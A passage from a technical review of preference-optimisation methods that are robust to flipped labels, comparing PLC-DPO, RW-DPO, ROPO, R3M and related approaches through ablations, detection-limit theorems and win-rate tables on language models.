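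At a margin of +0.5, the network agrees with the label, but PLC-DPO still pushes against it because the margin is below average. The last row shows that the limit on γ leaves the label with 15% of its plain DPO loss even when the flip state has all the weight. Below a margin of about −1.7, that remainder outweighs the reversal and pushes the margin back up, which limits how far the margin can fall when the network wrongly reverses a label.

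PLC-DPO adds negligible computation because it reuses probabilities that DPO already computes. On eight GPUs, 110 training steps took 377 seconds with PLC-DPO and 378 with DPO.

### What the ablations show

*PLC-DPO* reports the effect of removing one component at a time when training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, on UltraFeedback comparisons with no added flips. The table gives the average win rate against plain DPO on four benchmarks, as judged by a reward model.

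| Version | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.0% |
| No tie state | 57.6% |
| No running standardisation | 57.5% |
| Down-weighting only | 53.4% |
| No flip state | 51.6% |
| No warm-up or confidence gate | 48.9% |

The table covers only the four benchmarks on which the full method showed the clearest effects. The method scored 55.0%, 42.5% and 45.8% on the other three, so the table makes it look better than it is overall. Each version was trained only once, so the differences of about 1.5 points for the tie state and the standardisation could easily be due to chance. The differences for the flip state and for the warm-up and gate are more convincing.

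The flip state probably matters here because β is only 0.01, even though the earlier finding was that reversing a label adds little once its weight is low. With this β, the log-probability ratios of two responses must differ by 100 to give a margin of 1, so raw margins probably stayed small. Near zero, a reversed label produces almost as large a gradient as the original did. If so, wrong reversals also do more harm here than they would at large negative margins.

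Further runs on the larger Qwen2.5-7B help to separate the effect of the warm-up from that of the gate. With the gate but no warm-up, the average win rate on three benchmarks was 57.9%, compared with 58.3% at the default warm-up of 7%. The gate, or the gradual rise in γ, therefore seems to matter more than the warm-up, at least on data without added errors. Warm-ups of 3% and 15% both did better than the default, at 61.6% and 64.4%, while 30% gave 59.1%. There is no obvious reason for a dip at 7%, so these figures probably carry several points of noise. Raising the maximum γ to 0.95 gave 62.4%, so there is no sign that stronger corrections did harm.

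### Testing for self-confirmation

*PLC-DPO* tests whether the routing finds real errors in a run where 20% of the labels were flipped. The flip weight averaged 0.473 on the flipped labels and 0.197 on the others. These averages imply that about 38% of the total flip weight fell on flipped labels, almost twice their share of the data. The AUROC was 0.731, meaning that a random flipped label had a 73.1% chance of getting a higher flip weight than a random unflipped one, compared with 50% for guessing.

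In a second check, the flip weights on 8,000 held-out comparisons predicted where an independent reward model would disagree with the dataset's label, with an AUROC of 0.779. The reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels. This is good evidence that the margins reflect more than the network's own mistakes. However, the network had not trained on these comparisons, so the test can't show whether the network reinforced its errors on its training comparisons.

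The third check lengthened the warm-up on the flipped data from 7% to 30%. If early mistakes were reinforcing themselves, a later start should have made the flags noticeably better. The AUROC barely changed, at 0.734, although the average win rate rose from 71.0% to 73.6%. Early mistakes could have done little harm anyway, since the first fifth of training accounted for only 1.9% of the total correction.

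The same paper also tested how well the flip weight picked out flips placed on "hard" pairs, and the result was less reassuring.

| Share of labels corrupted | Labels routed mainly to flip | Flip weight, corrupted | Flip weight, others | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 0.074 | 0.275 | 0.293 |
| 10% | 35% | 0.179 | 0.354 | 0.368 |
| 20% | 44% | 0.401 | 0.421 | 0.493 |
| 30% | 50% | 0.554 | 0.434 | 0.592 |

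*PLC-DPO* emphasises that the average flip weight rises with corruption. But at 5% and 10% corruption, the corrupted labels had much lower flip weights than the original labels, so the method treated the planted errors as more reliable. Some original labels are surely wrong too, but that can't explain why the planted errors had such low flip weights. The network may have learned these errors, or they may have fallen on pairs where it already ranked the wrong response higher.

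Luo and colleagues found that PLC-DPO did not usefully target flipped labels when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with it for two epochs. They recomputed the routing from the finished model at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The share of the correction that fell on flipped labels equalled the flip rate each time, as it would if the method had chosen labels at random. For RW-DPO the shares were 26%, 43% and 51%. The comparison is not quite even, because the RW-DPO weights were those used during the second epoch, while the PLC-DPO weights came from a model that had already trained on every label twice. If memorisation hides errors late in training, it would hurt the PLC-DPO measurement more. PLC-DPO nevertheless maintained its win rate as flips increased, so its benefit may come partly from restraining the margins in general rather than from finding the wrong labels.

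The tie state also barely distinguishes ties from other comparisons. When 30% of the comparisons were between responses with equal scores, the average tie weight was 0.094 on those comparisons and 0.084 on the rest. The clean weight on the tied comparisons was still 0.711.

### Discarding labels by rank or by threshold

ROPO makes a simpler decision about each label, but less often. It gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1, and requires the weights to add up to a fixed share of the number of comparisons, such as 80%, so that it can't reduce the total loss by setting every weight to zero. The total loss is then lowest when the 80% of comparisons with the lowest losses have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. ROPO alternates between training on the comparisons it keeps and choosing again which ones to keep.

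Liang and colleagues prove that this process converges, since neither step can raise the total loss, but it does not necessarily converge to the correct labels. The budget is also a guess about the error rate, so a clean dataset loses a fifth of its comparisons just as a noisy one does, and many of those will be hard cases the network could have learned from. To compensate, ROPO samples new responses for the prompts in the lost comparisons.

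Some flips survive the filter, so ROPO also changes the training loss. Its gradient weight is

weight = 4a/(1 + a)² · (1 − σ(m)) · (1 + aσ(m))

where a is a constant of at least 1. This amounts to adding a times the probability of the opposite label to the plain loss, and then rescaling. At a = 10, the weight is 0.99 at a margin of 0, 0.64 at −2 and 0.38 at −4. It never falls below 0.33 for a contradicted label, so only the filter can remove a label completely, and nothing can reverse it.

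RIME, which trains simulated robots, uses thresholds on the loss instead of a fixed share. If every correct label has a loss of at most ρ, the network gives each of them a probability of at least exp(−ρ). A flipped label then has a probability of at most 1 − exp(−ρ), and so a loss of at least −log(1 − exp(−ρ)). For ρ = 0.3, flipped labels have losses above 1.35 and are easy to separate. The gap disappears at ρ = 0.69, the loss of a network that gives both labels equal probability, because the bound is then also 0.69.

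In practice, RIME sets ρ to the largest loss among the labels it accepted at the last update. It adds an allowance for variation in the losses and shrinks this allowance over time, so the filter becomes stricter. It trains on labels whose loss is below the resulting threshold and reverses those whose loss is above a second, fixed threshold. It leaves the labels in between out of that update.

Cheng and colleagues recognise that wrong selections can accumulate, so they pretrain the reward model before it sees any preference labels. It learns to predict the bonus for reaching unfamiliar states that the robot uses to explore. They report that this pretraining is crucial when labels are scarce. But the bonus doesn't measure how well the robot performs the task, so it's unclear how much pretraining improves the first judgements about labels. Much of the benefit may come from the reward changing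 less abruptly when preference training begins, which keeps the robot from forgetting what it learned while exploring.

### Ensembles and consistency checks

Averaging the margins of the ten reward models that Wang and colleagues trained gives a steadier margin than a single network does. The average margin was negative, contradicting the label, for about 25% of the HH-RLHF training data. The standard deviation across the models was highest where the average margin was most negative or most positive, so disagreement between the models is not by itself a sign of a wrong label.

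All ten models were trained on the same labels, in different random orders. Averaging their scores removes random differences between runs, but not errors that every model learns from the data. It also does not prevent memorisation from affecting the scores, because each model was trained on the labels it scored. Training each model on part of the data and scoring only the rest would fix the memorisation problem without extra compute, but would not remove a bias shared by the annotators.

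*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, July 2026) introduces PACMR-DPO, which instead tests whether the network's preferences are stable. For each comparison, a small second network takes the margin and the sum of the two responses' implicit rewards and returns a weight between 0 and 1 that multiplies the DPO loss.

To train the weighting network, PACMR-DPO first makes a trial update of the language model with the current weights. It then takes other comparisons and translates their prompts into Chinese and back into English, without changing the responses. If the trial model prefers one response with a probability of at least 0.6 under the original prompt, it should prefer the same one under the translated prompt. The weighting network learns to favour labels whose gradients improve this agreement. Finally, PACMR-DPO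 makes the real update to the language model with the revised weights.

The table shows how well this works when labels are flipped at random in two datasets, TL;DR summaries of Reddit posts and HH dialogues. The last column, calculated from the average weights, gives the share of the total weight still on flipped labels.

| Data and flip rate | Average weight, unflipped | Average weight, flipped | Flipped labels' share of the weight |
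|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 10% |
| TL;DR, 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 33% |
| HH, 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 15% |
| HH, 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 39% |

The weights roughly halve the effective flip rate in the easiest case and barely change it in the hardest. Qu and colleagues also tried a fixed weight of σ(m), which requires no second network. The learned weights' win rate against plain DPO was 2.5 to 11.8 points higher than the fixed weight's in five of six settings and slightly lower in the sixth. In four of six settings, the learned weights also beat a version that trained the weighting network on clean labels. This is surprising, since their training signal contains no human judgement, but the clean set was small and may have represented the data poorly.

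The consistency test is only partly independent of the network. A model that always ranks the longer response higher will usually still do so after someone rewords the prompt, so it passes the test even when the longer response is worse.

### What the extra evidence costs

| Method | Evidence about a label | Work beyond ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | Current margin | A little arithmetic per comparison |
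| RW-DPO | Current margin | One formula per comparison, repeated as needed |
| ROPO | Loss after a round of training | Scoring the dataset between rounds, and sampling new responses |
| RIME | Current loss | Teaching the reward model to predict novelty |
| Ensemble | Average margin of ten models | Ten reward models before the final one |
| PACMR-DPO | Agreement across reworded prompts | Translation, plus a trial update, a second batch and two extra loss evaluations per step |

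PACMR-DPO approximates the derivative through the trial update by perturbing the language model slightly in each direction along the consistency gradient and measuring how each comparison's loss changes. This requires only forward passes and takes far less compute than exact differentiation would. The method also trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

A reward model trained on other data would take less compute than an ensemble because it needs only one scoring pass. Its errors are also less likely to match those in the labels. Liang and colleagues object that such a teacher may be wrong about a specialised domain. They also note that filtering labels by a teacher's confidence did not help against random flips when Gao and colleagues tried it.

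## How many wrong labels can be identified

On a language model, at most half of the labels that RW-DPO flagged were really flipped. A better method might improve on this, but no method can tell whether a single label on a close comparison is wrong, because the label contains too little information.

### Why one label is not enough

RW-DPO gives each comparison its own reliability weight w. Suppose we know the true reward, and one output is better by 2. The label favours that output with probability 0.88 if w = 1 and 0.73 if w = 0.8, so seeing the label once barely helps us choose between these weights. The likelihood is always highest at an extreme, w = 1 if the label agrees with the reward and w = 0 if it doesn't. More comparisons don't help, because each one adds its own weight. Luo and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably estimate weights between 0 and 1 without repeat labels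 or further structure. *InstanT* (2023) proves that the minimum is three independent labels per item, which is consistent with the earlier example of annotators' agreement rates.

The average reliability of the labels is much easier to estimate than which labels are wrong. Suppose 10,000 comparisons all have a true reward difference of 2, and 10% of the labels are flipped. About 80.5% of the labels will favour the better output, instead of the 88.1% expected without flips, and this gap is easy to detect in a sample this large. But of the 1,954 labels that favour the worse output, about 881 are flips and 1,073 correctly record that the annotator preferred the worse output, and the labels alone can't be used to tell the two groups apart.

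If the reward is also unknown and the weights are unconstrained, the labels cannot help distinguish a good reward model from a bad one. Any reward model, even one that ranks everything backwards, can fit the labels arbitrarily closely by setting w = 1 where it agrees with the label and w = 0 elsewhere.

### What a shared reward and sparsity add

A shared reward function limits which labels can be right together. If three labels rank A over B, B over C, and C over A, as in the Crowd-BT example, at least one contradicts the true ranking. Sparsity, the assumption that few labels are wrong, makes one error more plausible than two, but it doesn't show which label is wrong, because reversing any one of the three removes the contradiction.

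Further comparisons can identify which label in a cycle is wrong. Suppose the true order of four outputs is A, B, C, D, annotators compare all six pairs, and the only wrong label ranks D over A. This label forms one cycle with A over B and B over D, and another with A over C and C over D. It is the only label in both cycles, so reversing it is the only single change that makes the labels consistent.

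If the wrong label instead ranks C over B, all six labels fit the order A, C, B, D. An error between neighbours in the ranking therefore cannot be detected from the labels alone.

*Robust Statistical Ranking* (2014) applies this reasoning to crowdsourced comparisons. The method isolates the cyclic part of the judgements, which no scores can explain, and uses an absolute-value penalty to attribute it to a few outliers. *CURATRON* (2024) instead assumes that the true pairwise results for a set of responses form a low-rank table, and that only a few entries are corrupt. Its theorem guarantees that the flagged entries are corrupt, but not that the method finds all the corrupt entries.

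Both methods work best with many comparisons among the same items. In language model data, a response rarely appears in more than a few comparisons, so labels usually conflict only when the reward model's shared parameters can't fit them all. With a linear reward, for example, if the difference in features between the first and second response is the same in two comparisons, both labels should favor the same position. A network flexible enough to rank every comparison independently could fit every label, so it couldn't reveal any errors.

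### The detection limit

Luo and colleagues work out how well anyone could detect a flipped label under ideal conditions. They assume that the true reward is known and that each label is equally likely to be faithful or flipped. If d is the true reward difference between the two outputs, a faithful label favours the better output with probability σ(|d|), and a flipped one does so with probability σ(−|d|). The best test is therefore to classify a label as flipped exactly when it favours the worse output.

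This test makes two kinds of error. It wrongly flags a faithful label that happens to favour the worse output, and it misses a flipped label that happens to favour the better one. Each has probability σ(−|d|), so the overall error rate is

error = 1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

The last column of the table gives the probability that a label favouring the worse output is a flip in the more realistic case where only 10% of labels are flipped.

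| True reward difference | Error rate of the best test | Expected errors in 20,000 labels | Chance of a flip, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 5,379 | 23% |
| 2 | 12% | 2,384 | 45% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 360 | 86% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 49 | 98% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.9 | 99.96% |

When a label contradicts the true reward, the odds that it was flipped rise by a factor of exp(|d|), where d is the true reward difference between the two responses. If flips are rare, |d| must be large for a flip to be the more likely explanation. At a flip rate of 10%, it must be at least 2.2. For pairs with smaller differences, the most accurate strategy is to flag no labels, which misses every flip among them.

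Many real comparisons are probably in this range, since a true difference of 2 would by itself account for the disagreement between MT-Bench labellers.

In Luo and colleagues' language-model experiments with 10% to 30% of labels flipped at random, RW-DPO flagged 30–31% of the flipped labels and 11–13% of the others. By the same calculation, a flag raised the odds of a flip by a factor of 2.3 to 2.9, about as much as a contradiction does when the true difference in reward is 1. Either many of the comparisons were close or the language model's margins were a poor guide to the true reward, but the flags can't distinguish between these explanations.

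The limit applies to a single label when nothing else is known about its reliability. An annotator's record on other comparisons can change the prior odds that the label is wrong, and repeat labels add evidence about the comparison itself.

### Recovering every flip

Identifying every flip in a dataset is much harder than identifying most of them. If all n comparisons have a true difference of d, the best test makes about n·exp(−|d|) errors. This falls below one only when |d| exceeds log n, which is 9.9 for 20,000 labels. At a difference of 10, a faithful annotator would choose the worse output only once in about 22,000 comparisons.

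Luo and colleagues prove that if every difference is at least (1 + ε) log n, for some fixed ε above zero, the chance of any error is at most 1/n^ε. For 20,000 labels and ε = 0.5, differences of at least 14.9 keep the chance of any error below 1%. They also prove that if a fixed share of the comparisons have differences below a fixed bound, and each label is flipped with probability one half, every method's chance of recovering all the flips falls to zero as the dataset grows.

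More data therefore makes perfect recovery harder, because there are more chances to make a mistake. Each doubling of the dataset raises the required difference by 0.69. Real datasets always include close calls, so no method with one label per comparison can reliably find every flip.

A reward model can be useful even if some wrong labels go undetected. The flips that are hardest to detect are on close comparisons, where they do relatively little damage to the ranking but more to the estimated size of the rewards. Luo and colleagues explain that when reward differences are large, clear-cut comparisons determine the direction of a linear reward, meaning the relative weights of its features, while close calls determine its overall scale. A flip on a close call looks just like an ordinary Bradley–Terry error, so if there are many such flips, annotators seem less decisive than they are and every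 method will misjudge the scale.

### What the theorems about RW-DPO guarantee

An estimator is consistent if its error shrinks to zero as the data grow. Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO consistently estimates the direction of the reward and the reliability weights, even if a fixed share of the labels is flipped. The main conditions are:

- The reward is a weighted sum of a fixed number of bounded features.
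- The true reward differences grow with the dataset, faster than log n.
- Few comparisons are nearly tied.
- Every label is either fully faithful or fully flipped.
- The initial DPO fit points in almost the right direction, with an error that shrinks to zero.
- The user lowers the cut c towards zero as the dataset grows.

Under these conditions, the share of flipped labels that RW-DPO misses and the share of correct labels that it flags both shrink to zero. It also fully reverses the flipped labels it detects, though this may take a second pass.

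The condition that differences grow is a mathematical device, since collecting more comparisons doesn't make people's preferences clearer. Without it, a fixed share of comparisons would stay below the detection limit. The theorem is therefore most relevant to datasets in which nearly all comparisons are very clear.

The condition on the initial fit matters even more. The theorem holds however the flips depend on the features, and even when more than half of the labels are flipped, as long as the initial fit is good. The assumption that most labels are reliable matters only because it helps produce such a fit. The theorem also doesn't show that repeated passes improve the direction. Its error bound more than triples with each pass, so it covers only a fixed number of passes.

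If labels are flipped at random at a rate below one half, and the features are symmetrically distributed, ordinary logistic regression should find the right direction and only underestimate the scale. Luo and colleagues expect plain DPO to meet their condition in this case, but they don't prove it for growing rewards.

The condition fails in the earlier case, where flips follow a biased rule. If features are spread evenly over a ball and a biased linear rule points 36 degrees away from the true one, the two rules disagree on 36/180, or 20%, of comparisons. If exactly those labels are flipped, preferring sparse corrections leads to the biased rule, because it fits the dataset with no corrections, while the true rule requires correcting 20% of the labels.

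### Which experiments the theorems cover

The consistency theorems also require λ to be no larger than the square of the saturation weight. λ exceeds this limit in every setting Luo and colleagues report. In the language model runs, the cut was 0.85 and the saturation weight was 0.005, so λ was 1.34 and the limit was 0.000025.

A further result holds for a fixed cut if the settings permit reversal and the algorithm repeats the weight update until the weights settle. It covers the earlier worked example with c = 1 and a saturation weight of 0.3, but the reward must still be linear and meet the other conditions. It doesn't cover the language model runs, because reversal at a cut of 0.85 requires a saturation weight above 0.173.

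Luo and colleagues state that the theory does not cover their language model settings. Flagged labels in those runs kept weights above one half, so they still moved the model toward the reported preference. They write that the most one can expect is a bias "of the order of the flip rate". The theory also assumes that each step uses the full dataset, whereas the language model runs updated the weights in small batches.

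### R3M's theorem

Bukharin and colleagues prove a result about R3M for a finite set of prompts and responses, where each prompt–response pair has its own reward. At most s of the n comparisons have a nonzero true shift, and both the rewards and the shifts are bounded. With λ = 1/n, they show that

reward error + shift error ≤ (4/γ²) · (4s + C₀K)/n

The reward error is the mean squared error of the reward differences, and the shift error is the mean squared error of the shifts. K is the number of prompts times the number of responses. C₀ and γ are constants, where γ is at most 1/4 and decreases as the bounds on the rewards and shifts increase.

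The right-hand side shrinks to zero only if s/n, the share of wrong labels, does too. For example, if the number of wrong labels grew in proportion to the square root of n, a dataset with 100 wrong labels in 10,000 comparisons would have 1,000 in a million, and the error rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%. There is no reason to expect annotators to improve like this as they label more data.

If the share of wrong labels stays at 10%, the bound never falls below 25.6, even with the most favourable value of γ. It therefore allows a typical error of about 5 in each reward difference, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

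### Why λ = 1/n switches off the shifts

The choice of λ causes a more basic problem. The theorem concerns the printed objective, not the version that the update rule uses:

objective = −(1/n) Σ log σ(mᵢ + δᵢ) + λ Σ |δᵢ|

Their Lemma 7.3 shows that the derivative of the likelihood term with respect to any one shift is at most 1/n in size. Its exact size is (1 − σ(mᵢ + δᵢ))/n, which is strictly below 1/n. At λ = 1/n, the penalty rises by 1/n for each unit of shift. A positive shift therefore always increases the penalty by more than it improves the likelihood term, and a negative shift makes both terms worse.

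Every estimated shift is therefore exactly zero, regardless of the rewards or how strongly a label contradicts them. For example, suppose one of 20,000 comparisons has a margin of −10. Raising its shift from zero would reduce the likelihood term at a rate of 0.99995/20,000 but increase the penalty at a rate of 1/20,000, so the shift stays at zero. Because all the shifts are zero, the estimator in the theorem is ordinary maximum likelihood with bounded rewards.

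The formula R3M uses in training gives the same answer. A value of 1/n in the averaged objective corresponds to λ = 1 for each comparison. The gradient weight is then capped at 1, a value it never reaches in ordinary training.

A slightly smaller λ doesn't fix the proof, which requires λ to be at least as large as the largest derivative at the true shifts. Suppose the bounds on the rewards keep every margin between −M and M, and no true shift is larger than C. These bounds guarantee the condition only if λ is at least σ(M + C)/n. At that value, no comparison gets a positive shift, because its margin would have to be below −(M + C). A smaller λ might still meet the condition on a particular dataset, but checking this would require knowing the true shifts.

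Bukharin and colleagues write that R3M can consistently learn the reward "and identify outliers" when outliers are sufficiently rare. The theorem doesn't support the claim about outliers, because the estimator it describes doesn't flag any labels as wrong. The error in its estimated shifts is at most C²s/n, which shrinks because nearly all the true shifts are zero. The bound on the reward error applies equally to the plain Bradley–Terry loss, so it can't show that R3M is more robust than that loss.

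This doesn't invalidate the experiments, which used values of λ that produce nonzero shifts. But it means the evidence that R3M can identify wrong labels comes from those experiments, not from the theorem.

### Protecting the policy without finding the bad labels

A method can limit the damage from wrong labels without identifying them. *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) studied deliberate corruption of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, because people who profit from a ranking have an incentive to manipulate it. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) extended this kind of analysis to learning a policy. The attacker in that paper sees the whole dataset and can arbitrarily change both the outputs and the labels in up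 to a fixed share ε of the comparisons.

The algorithm estimates a linear reward by trimmed maximum likelihood. Like ROPO, it alternates between choosing which comparisons to keep and refitting the reward to them. It keeps a share 1 − ε of the data and stops when another round barely improves the fit.

Trimming alone doesn't protect against altered outputs, because one comparison with an extreme feature difference can outweigh many correct ones. Mandal and colleagues therefore rescale the features using a robust estimate of their covariance, and filter out extreme comparisons before fitting the reward.

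When the data don't cover every direction in the feature space, many rewards may fit about equally well. The method then keeps every reward whose likelihood is close to the maximum and looks for a policy that performs well even under the least favourable of them. It measures performance relative to a reference policy because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

The guarantee bounds how far the resulting policy falls short of a target policy. With enough data, this bound depends on ε and on which behaviour the dataset covers.

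| What the dataset covers | Bound grows roughly as | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction in the feature space | ε | Falls by about half |
| The directions that matter for the target policy | ε^(1/4) | Falls by 16% |
| The same, plus a stronger condition on the target policy's average features | √ε | Falls by 29% |

Some error of order ε is unavoidable. In the example with features spread over a ball, if a well-chosen 5% of the labels are flipped, a rule 9 degrees from the true one fits every clear-cut label, and more data can't correct this. RW-DPO's theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the first fit already points in the right direction.

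The trimmed comparisons aren't necessarily the corrupted ones, and Mandal and colleagues don't claim that they are. A flipped label that looks plausible can stay in the dataset while a correct label on an unusual case is removed. The guarantee only limits how much harm the remaining errors can do.

The bounds are also too loose to give practical limits on harm. The √ε bound includes a factor of d^(3/2), where d is the number of features. With 1,000 features, that factor is about 32,000, but the rewards in a one-step problem can differ by at most about 63. The bounds are more useful for showing how the damage grows with the error rate. Mandal and colleagues tested their approach only in preliminary grid-world simulations, and they describe a test on language models as interesting but challenging.

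*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal et al., 2026) extends the analysis to several agents with different rewards. Each comparison has one label per agent, and the aim is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The paper bounds the total that agents could still gain through such changes. This bound grows almost in proportion to ε if the data cover every direction, and as √ε if they cover only an equilibrium and the ways one agent could depart from it.

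Neither of these algorithms is practical to run, so Nika and colleagues also consider coarse correlated equilibria, in which agents may coordinate their actions and none gains by opting out in advance. A much faster algorithm achieves this weaker goal with the same √ε dependence.

Both papers assume linear rewards. Nika and colleagues explain that dropping this assumption would require corruption-robust maximum likelihood methods for a wider class of models, and say they know of none. So no comparable guarantee is available for neural network reward models.

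## Tests on language models

Luo and colleagues compared five losses on a Qwen2.5-1.5B model already fine-tuned on ordinary dialogues, using the training recipe and evaluation code of *PLC-DPO*. They trained the model on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, with 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels flipped at random and three random seeds per rate. They then used a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to compare the trained models' answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels. A score of 50 means that a model did as well as this reference model.

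| Method, two epochs | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO, given the true rate | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO, given the true rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

DPO's win rate falls 15 points as the flip rate rises, while the win rates of PLC-DPO and RW-DPO don't fall. RW-DPO's apparent rise and its difference from PLC-DPO could easily be noise, because its standard deviation across seeds reached 2.9 points at 30% flips. The result also doesn't depend on the exact cut, since cuts of 0.85, 1 and 1.25 gave win rates within 0.1 points of each other in the tuning run.

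### Random flips as lost training time

With β at 0.01, margins stay small early in training, so each label pushes the model about equally hard towards the response it marks as better. If a share e of the labels is flipped, the average push towards the better response is 1 − 2e times as strong as with clean labels. To a first approximation, random flips slow training without changing its direction.

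One can check this by multiplying the number of epochs by 1 − 2e, which gives an equivalent amount of clean training.

| DPO run | Equivalent clean epochs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch, 30% flips | 0.4 | 26.4 |
| 1 epoch, 20% flips | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 1 epoch, 10% flips | 0.8 | 33.6 |
| 2 epochs, 30% flips | 0.8 | 34.5 |
| 1 epoch, no flips | 1.0 | 37.8 |
| 2 epochs, 20% flips | 1.2 | 41.7 |
| 2 epochs, 10% flips | 1.6 | 45.9 |
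| 2 epochs, no flips | 2.0 | 50.0 |

The calculation is crude but fits the results well. Two epochs with 30% of labels flipped should be equivalent to one epoch with 10% flipped, and their scores differ by less than a point.

DPO's accuracy on clean held-out comparisons supports the same conclusion. After two epochs, it was 66.7% with no flips and 65.3% with 30% of labels flipped. The flips lowered DPO's win rate by 15 points but barely changed which responses it preferred.

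This also explains why cDPO and rDPO made no difference after one epoch. At a margin of zero, each multiplies every gradient by a constant, which the AdamW optimizer in this recipe largely cancels. Averaged over the three flip rates, DPO scored 30.0, rDPO 30.4 and cDPO 29.3. The three separated only in the second epoch, when margins were larger.

After one epoch, RW-DPO and PLC-DPO were well ahead of DPO. RW-DPO scored 48.8, 46.2, 40.1 and 31.6 as the flip rate rose from 0% to 30%. Judging by DPO's scores in the table, one epoch of RW-DPO matched 1.7 to 2.0 epochs of DPO, and one epoch of PLC-DPO matched 1.8 to 1.9. This advantage didn't grow with the flip rate, as it should have if the methods had gained mainly by finding the flipped labels.

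The speed-up probably occurs because both methods weaken or reverse labels that contradict the model's predictions. The resulting labels mostly reinforce those predictions, so the model's margins grow faster. Both methods also standardise the margins before using them to correct labels, so the corrections can be large even when the raw margins are tiny.

But a constant speed-up doesn't explain the second epoch. With 30% of the labels flipped, it would give a score of about 43 to 46, and both methods scored at least 54. Either the methods' corrections had become better at finding wrong labels by then, or the faster growth of the margins had compounded.

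### Detection or a different course of training

RW-DPO flagged only 30–31% of the flipped labels, and its flags were too inaccurate for detection alone to explain its win rate. The method couldn't reverse labels at these settings, and ignoring every flagged label would have reduced the share of wrong labels in the remaining data from 10% to 8%, from 20% to 16%, or from 30% to 26%. Judging by DPO's scores at different flip rates, going from 30% to 26% is worth about three points, but RW-DPO led DPO by 20.6 points at the 30% flip rate.

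DPO scores about 50 with unflipped labels, so even perfect detection of the flips would presumably have raised its score only to that level. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO both scored higher, even when no labels had been flipped. They may have been correcting errors in UltraFeedback itself, but that should also have made their preferences on held-out comparisons more accurate, at least when judged against error-free labels. After two epochs on the unflipped data, RW-DPO's accuracy was 65.1% and PLC-DPO's was 64.0%, compared with 66.7% for DPO. With 30% of labels flipped, their accuracy was 61.2% and 61.0%, while DPO's was 65.3%.

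Held-out accuracy is an imperfect check, because a model can rank other models' responses poorly and still write good ones. Luo and colleagues note that accuracy didn't track the quality of the generated answers in these tests, where cDPO had the highest accuracy but the lowest win rates. Still, a method that recovered the true preferences should do better on both measures.

The obvious alternative explanation is regularization in a broad sense, meaning a change to training that would help whichever labels it affected. Regularization usually restrains a model so that it doesn't fit noise, and some evidence suggests that PLC-DPO does this in longer runs. In *PLC-DPO*'s experiments on HH-RLHF, every method eventually made the model worse, because the training responses were poorer than those it could already write, but the decline came much later with PLC-DPO. About 45% of the way through training,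 its win rate on HH-RLHF prompts was 87.8%, compared with 62.0–73.8% for the other methods. In the one-epoch runs on UltraFeedback, however, PLC-DPO seems to help more by speeding up training than by restraining the model.

An ablation in *PLC-DPO* rules out one simple version of this explanation. Rescaling the margins without correcting any labels gave an average win rate of 51.2%, compared with 59.0% for the full method. The earlier seven-point drop from removing the flip state shows that reversal matters, but not why. When the margin is near zero, reversing a label reinforces the model's current preference whether or not the label was wrong.

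Four further controls would help to separate the explanations:

- **Leave the flips alone.** Because the experimenter knows which labels are flipped, the method can apply its corrections only to the others. If the win rate stays the same, finding the flips isn't what produces it.
- **Correct only the flips.** Discarding or reversing exactly the flipped labels would show the most that detection could contribute.
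- **Shuffle the weights within each batch.** This keeps the number and size of the corrections but breaks their link to the margins. A surviving gain would come from weaker gradients in general.
- **Train DPO further.** More epochs or a higher learning rate could move DPO as far from the reference model as the corrected model had moved. A comparison at equal distance and equal response length would remove any advantage from faster training.

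The first control is the most informative. The third is weaker than it looks. If shuffling removes the gain, the margins matter, but perhaps only because they speed up training.

### The 57-cell comparison

*PLC-DPO* reports a much larger comparison, without adding label flips. It covers 57 combinations of training data, model and benchmark, using models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Every method was trained for one epoch with a single fixed recipe. Skywork-Reward-V2 again judged the answers, this time against those from a model trained with DPO on the same data. The table adds two competing methods, Dr. DPO, which protects the average loss against a worst-case mixture of labels, and γ-PO, which gives each comparison its own target margin.

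| Method | UltraFeedback (21 cells) | HH-Golden (15) | Nectar-60k (14) | ORPO-mix-40k (7) | All 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.7 | 74.3 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 60.5 |
| rDPO | 45.4 | 78.9 | 49.2 | 48.1 | 55.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 50.2 | 52.7 | 48.5 | 49.2 | 50.3 |
| γ-PO | 49.6 | 51.2 | 48.7 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| RE-PO | 48.0 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| ROPO | 59.6 | 39.0 | 34.6 | 48.9 | 46.7 |

PLC-DPO's average is five points above the next method's, but much of the difference between methods comes from HH-Golden. That dataset replaces the preferred responses in HH-RLHF with higher-quality ones, so its labels should be among the most reliable of the four datasets. PLC-DPO still beat DPO by 24 points there, and rDPO beat it by 29. Gains that large are unlikely to come from correcting wrong labels. On the other three datasets, PLC-DPO averages 55.6 and rDPO 47.1.

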